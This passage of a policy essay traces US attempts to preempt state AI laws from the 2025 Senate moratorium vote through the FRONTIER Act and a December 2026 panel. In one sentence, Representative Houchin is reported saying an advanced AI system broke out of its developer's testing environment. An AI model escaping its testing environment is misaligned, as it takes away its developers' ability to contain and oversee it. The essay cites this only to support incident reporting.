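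Supporters replied that the pause would give Congress time to write a federal AI law. Michael Richards (2025) made this case for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in June. Thierer argued in R Street Institute's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* that a moratorium would give the market time to grow and help American companies compete with China. In a letter to Senate leaders, Alliance for the Future (2025) added that technology-neutral laws would still protect people during the pause.

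The reply about existing law is reasonable for harms that existing law covers, but it doesn't help with duties that legislatures created specifically for AI, such as publishing a safety plan for a frontier model. The reply about time is weaker. Companies want a federal law largely because of the state laws, so ten years of relief from those laws would leave them much less reason to accept federal obligations. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who became one of the moratorium's main advocates in the House, had seen the problem in February, when he told a technology conference, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

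The provision also went further than much of the industry had requested. TechNet had suggested a moratorium only on state laws about developing frontier models, and only until national standards were in place. OpenAI had asked for preemption along with a voluntary federal framework. A lobbyist opposed to the moratorium told Obsolete that the push came mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that larger companies wanted the same thing but were afraid of looking greedy.

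Congress had previously restricted state rules without replacing them with federal ones, but on narrower subjects. In 1998 it paused new state taxes on internet access, and later made the pause permanent. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut federal regulation of them too. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, that act left states in charge of airport zoning, liability for damaged luggage and much else. An aviation law as broad as the proposed 2025 moratorium would have suspended nearly every state rule about airplanes.

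### The vote on July 1

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium at about 4:30 in the morning, during a 27-hour session on amendments to the budget bill. According to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), Blackburn sponsored the amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine. Issue One, a political reform group, also credits Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, as Common Dreams reported, so Cruz voted to remove his own measure.

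Cruz still supported the moratorium, and Politico's *Trump and Big Tech lose in the latest jockeying over AI regulation* reported that he had threatened to bring it back. He and other supporters most likely voted to remove it because they expected it to lose. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly signed a letter asking for its removal, and Collins was sponsoring the amendment. Once Blackburn gave up on the compromise, the moratorium had almost certainly lost. Supporters would have gained nothing by voting to keep it, and opponents could have accused them of siding with technology companies against children.

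The party's leaders also had a larger bill to pass. The Senate approved it 51–50 later that day, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. The bill had to return to the House, where the first version had passed by a single vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had promised to oppose it if it still included the moratorium.

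The 99 senators who voted against the moratorium included some who rejected any preemption, some who would have accepted it alongside federal rules, and some who supported the moratorium but saw that it had failed. Nobody can tell from the roll call how large each group was. Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) reported that senators had split largely along party lines in mid-May, which suggests that many Republicans were at least open to a moratorium.

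The vote mainly shows opposition to this version of the moratorium. Its sponsors had shortened it, added exemptions and attached it to a bill their party badly wanted to pass, but they still could not keep the support of 50 Republican senators. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed it, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* notes, and so had 260 Republican state legislators. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against the measure, said in Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill* that freezing state laws "without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter". His objection might not apply to a bill that includes such a replacement.

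### Where Democrats stood

Every Democratic senator voted to remove the moratorium. In a June 5 letter, California House Democrats (2025) expressed "strong objections" to the measure, which they called sweeping.

Some Democratic governors were more sympathetic. A spokesman for Colorado's Jared Polis said that he supported the moratorium, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. Ned Lamont of Connecticut worried about a "patchwork quilt of regulations", and Kathy Hochul of New York said that state-by-state rules were not "a model for inspiring innovation". O'Bagy quotes Lamont and Hochul in making TechNet's case for preemption. But disliking a patchwork of state laws doesn't imply wanting Congress to suspend them for a decade, and Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December.

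The moratorium may even have made it harder to defeat state bills one at a time, as Chamber of Progress was trying to do in New York that spring. Nancy Pelosi and other national Democrats had helped stop California's SB 1047 in 2024 by publicly opposing it. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that the industry had since tied its cause to Cruz and to Trump's budget bill, so national Democrats could no longer easily criticize a state AI law. The consultant was not a neutral source, and Hochul might have signed New York's RAISE Act anyway.

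Democratic votes matter more outside reconciliation because a preemption bill would then need 60 votes in the Senate, which in 2025 meant at least seven Democrats. The Institute for Law & AI wrote in November 2025 that "one or two influential Democrats" in Congress still considered preemption a priority. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Obernolte co-wrote the June 2026 draft bill for a three-year preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

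## Preemption efforts from July 2025 to December 2026

Four more attempts to limit state AI laws followed the moratorium's defeat. Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill in late 2025. When that failed, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a national AI law, and in June Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. The attempts differ in who would act, how long the limits would last, which state laws they would cover, and what federal duties AI companies would take on in return.

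| Attempt | Who would act | How long | Which state laws | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Congress | Never settled | State AI regulation in general | Narrow federal standards in some versions |
| Executive order, December 2025 | The president and federal agencies | Until a president revokes it | Laws the administration considers onerous | None directly |
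| White House framework, March 2026 | Congress | Not specified | Laws that impose "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome" national standard |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Congress | Three years | Laws on developing AI models | Transparency and audits |

### What Chamber of Progress has said since the vote

Kovacevich and Chamber of Progress do not appear to have taken a public position on any of the four attempts, so it is unclear which form of preemption they would accept. The group's comments on federal AI bills in this period were about children's use of chatbots. In September 2025 it joined R Street and other think tanks in asking Senate leaders to pause the CHAT Act, a bill by the Ohio Republican Jon Husted. The signatories said the bill "would endanger the privacy and data security of children and families", according to R Street Institute's *Tech-backed think tanks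 join on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill*. The next month the group criticized a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would ban companion chatbots for minors and make chatbot companies verify every user's age, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Would Ban Chatbot 'Companions' For Minors*.

Both bills would have applied nationwide, so the group evidently doesn't accept a rule just because it is federal. It objected to what the bills required, much as it did with state bills in California and Maryland.

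Chamber of Progress also did not sign a coalition letter of January 28, 2026 that asked Congress to temporarily preempt "certain" state AI laws. The letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), came from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group. Its signatories included three technology trade groups (CCIA, NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson. Chamber of Progress's absence is weak evidence that it disagreed. The letter praised President Trump, and many of the signatories were conservative or free-market groups, so a group that wants influence among Democrats had reason not to sign even if it liked the request. It also may not have been asked.

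The signatories left most of the details to Congress. They wanted "a limited period" of preemption but didn't specify how long it should last or which laws it should cover. They said existing laws would continue to apply while Congress wrote a national framework, but proposed no new federal duties in the meantime. Senators had heard much the same offer in 2025.

### The defense bill

Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, so legislators often attach unrelated measures that might not pass alone. By November 17, 2025, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering adding preemption to the bill, according to the Center for American Progress. Trump and his AI adviser, David Sacks, urged them to do so. The provision they wanted would have halted state efforts to hold companies responsible for harms from AI products, according to an article on ArcaMax, a news syndication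 site. Some versions would have replaced those efforts with a narrow set of federal standards.

In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, announced that the defense bill would not include preemption. MacKenzie credits a bipartisan backlash from state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned against the provision, so the account may give opponents too much credit. Because the defense bill was not a reconciliation bill, the provision would also have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

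### The executive order of December 11, 2025

Trump's order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but could not create one by itself. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) explains that the order relied on powers the president already had. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for some BEAD broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws.

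At the signing, Trump said there must be "a central source of approval" for AI developers (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). The order set up no approval process, and developers had not needed state approval to release a model.

TechNet welcomed the order as an "important step" toward consistent rules. Shatorah Roberson of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told PBS that the president lacked the authority to preempt state laws. The administration could answer that the order only directs federal agencies, which is an ordinary use of presidential power. That is a good defense, but if the order only directs agencies, state laws stay in force until an agency or a court acts against them. To win a lawsuit, the Justice Department has to show that a state law violates the Constitution or a federal statute. States that lost broadband money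 could argue that Congress never authorized the condition, and point out that the Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar one.

The order had produced little by June 2026. The Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous state laws, which also held up an FCC proceeding that depended on the list, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. The FTC had not issued its policy statement. The Justice Department had done more by intervening in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 AI act. Colorado soon replaced the act with a narrower one. The intervention may have added to the pressure on legislators, but businesses had been asking them to change the act since before it was signed. The replacement still regulates automated decisions, so Colorado still has AI rules of its own.

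The administration has also tried persuasion. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed an AI safety bill that the White House called unfixable. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 but plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Such pressure probably matters most in Republican states. The day after the order, the Democratic leader of Connecticut's state senate said the state would press ahead with broad regulation, PBS reported. Connecticut's AI law began to take effect ten months later.

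### The March 2026 framework and the talks that followed

In its framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for preemption, which Congress has the power to enact. The framework recommended preempting state AI laws "that impose undue burdens" and keeping states out of "areas better suited to the Federal Government", according to an ArcaMax op-ed that supported it.

Neither phrase helps Congress much in deciding which laws to displace. A company may regard a $5,000 notice as an undue burden, while a state may think a $60,000 audit is a fair price for preventing discrimination. Congress could settle this by listing the subjects states may not regulate. If it instead copied such a phrase into a statute, judges would have to weigh the costs and benefits of each state law.

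By June 2026 the White House was offering to support bills on children's online safety and deepfakes if Congress preempted some state AI laws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Marsha Blackburn led the negotiations. She had objected that the 2025 moratorium came before any federal protections, and a package that did both at once would meet that objection.

But the two halves of the trade concern different risks. A law that makes platforms safer for teenagers does little to stop an AI model from helping someone attack a power grid. If the package preempted state laws on catastrophic risk and added only protections for children, developers of frontier models would have fewer safety duties than before.

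### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan's draft, released on June 4, 2026, would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. In exchange, developers would face federal requirements on the same subject covering transparency and audits, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists among the key provisions. The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

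Suppose a state has two AI laws. One requires the developer of a frontier model to test before release whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The other requires an employer that ranks job applicants with AI to tell applicants that it does so, and to let rejected applicants ask for a human review.

The draft would suspend the testing law for three years, because that law regulates how a company develops a model. The developer would follow the federal rules instead. The hiring law would most likely survive, because it regulates how an employer uses a finished product. The draft would therefore do little for many of the businesses that complain about a patchwork of state laws. The invented company from earlier, which sells hiring software in ten states, would still have to prepare ten different notices.

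Now suppose the state also requires the maker of the hiring software to test it for racial bias before selling it. The state could accurately describe this as a civil rights rule about hiring, and the company could just as accurately describe it as a rule about developing AI. Colorado's new law raises a similar question, because it requires developers of automated decision systems to document their training data. A state could instead forbid employers to use software that nobody has tested for bias. That would be a rule about use, but every company that wanted to sell hiring software in the state would still have to run the tests. Lawsuits over such cases could easily take up much of the three years.

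### Objections to the draft and the sponsors' replies

Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) warned on June 18 that the draft would "effectively kill state AI safeguards". The signatories included unions, consumer advocates and environmental groups. If the draft bars only state laws on model development, their warning is too broad, because the hiring law in the example would survive. But the warning is accurate for laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. State officials could no longer enforce them, and if federal regulators were slow or unwilling to act, nobody else could step in.

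Congress could reduce that loss by letting states enforce the federal rules. The federal law on children's online privacy displaces inconsistent state laws but lets state attorneys general sue companies that break it. A similar AI law would give companies one set of rules with more than one enforcer, although attorneys general might interpret those rules differently.

Other critics thought the federal duties were too weak. Roll Call reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The trade group NetChoice praised the draft for creating a federal standard, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from parts of industry, as well as from labor and civil society.

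The sponsors first replied that they had published a draft in order to hear objections. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's office invited comments before any formal introduction of the bill. The sponsors also argued, in a statement quoted by DLA Piper, that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". A law that one party passes alone is easier for the other to repeal, and companies would gain little from a national rule that changed after each election.

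Their more substantial reply was a narrower bill. On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the larger draft. According to Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), it would require the following from frontier developers, with heavier duties for larger ones:

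- model cards, which are documents describing a model's abilities, limits and test results
- a framework for managing risks
- independent audits
- reports of safety incidents
- ongoing assessments

The bill would set a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. Its focus on catastrophic risk makes the line between federal and state authority easier to draw. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons is clearly about catastrophic risk, while testing hiring software for racial bias is not. Some hard cases would remain, such as a state law requiring developers to publish general information about training data.

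Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, said the bill would cover only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". That would protect startups from federal paperwork. But if preemption applied to every developer and the federal duties only to the largest, a smaller company with a dangerous model might have no specific safety duties. Congress could prevent this by preempting state law only for the companies that the federal duties cover.

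Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, defended the reporting requirement. She said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that companies shouldn't be able to keep such incidents private. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step, but supported it partly because he thought it could pass.

H.R. 9925 had not passed by early December. It is one of dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Scalise favors preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill rather than to Obernolte. Ted Lieu,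 a California Democrat, said House Democrats would have their own framework by the end of the year, according to ArcaMax. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law by then.

### Matching state laws instead

Companies could also get a single set of rules if states passed matching laws. According to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's top strategist, Chris Lehane, calls this approach "reverse federalism". A few large states would adopt nearly the same law and others would copy it, giving companies something close to a national standard without an act of Congress.

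California's and New York's rules on frontier models are already fairly similar. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a developer that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. Chamber of Progress has not endorsed Lehane's plan, although its advice to Maryland on chatbots followed similar reasoning.

Matching laws would keep state enforcement, which is what Demand Progress most wants to protect. They would give companies less security, because any legislature could change its version the following year. They also wouldn't help an Ohio voter who objects to living under rules California wrote.

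Stan notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that is trying to preempt state AI laws. Stan concludes that the companies care more about who makes the rules than about what the rules are. A simpler explanation for supporting both matching state laws and federal preemption is that a company that wants uniform rules may not mind where they come from. Brockman's donations also don't establish OpenAI's policy. State legislators still have some reason for suspicion, since a company that helps them write matching laws might later support a federal law that overrides them.

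### The 2026 elections and the December panel

Preemption also came up in the campaign for the November 2026 elections. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Perriello (2026), a former Democratic congressman from Virginia, compared it to NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement with Canada and Mexico that many American workers blame for factory closures. He reported from the campaign trail that ordinary people and the powerful think about AI very differently. The voters a politician talks to are not a random sample, and most of them had probably never read a preemption bill. The comparison may still worry Democrats considering a deal, because some members of their party were hurt politically by supporting NAFTA.

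On December 1, four weeks after the election, Fiefia debated Matt Schruers of CCIA and Alan Butler of EPIC at a Broadband Breakfast event in Washington. Keith reported that Fiefia would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is close to the division in the FRONTIER Act. Fiefia objected to the act's three-year bar on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Developers release several generations of models in that time, so a federal rule could be out of date well before states were free to respond. Congress could amend the law sooner, but its record since 2025 doesn't make that very likely.

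Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what matters is a harmonized national approach. He cited laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. These laws illustrate conflict better than a count of differing definitions does, although a company might satisfy some of them by checking a user's age and then deleting the data. The FRONTIER Act would probably not fix this conflict, because it concerns online safety rather than model development.

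Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections in federal law. States would keep their own laws, and courts would set aside a state rule only where it directly conflicted with the federal one. If the federal law were as strong as Butler wanted, states would have less reason to go further, and companies might end up with nearly uniform rules anyway. Companies that object to the strictest state laws would then have to follow similar rules everywhere.

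The panelists also discussed independent audits, which the FRONTIER Act would require. Fiefia said Utah lawmakers were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Schruers thought legislators should first decide what an audit measures, and suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Congress would face both problems too, and a mistake in a federal audit rule would affect every state.
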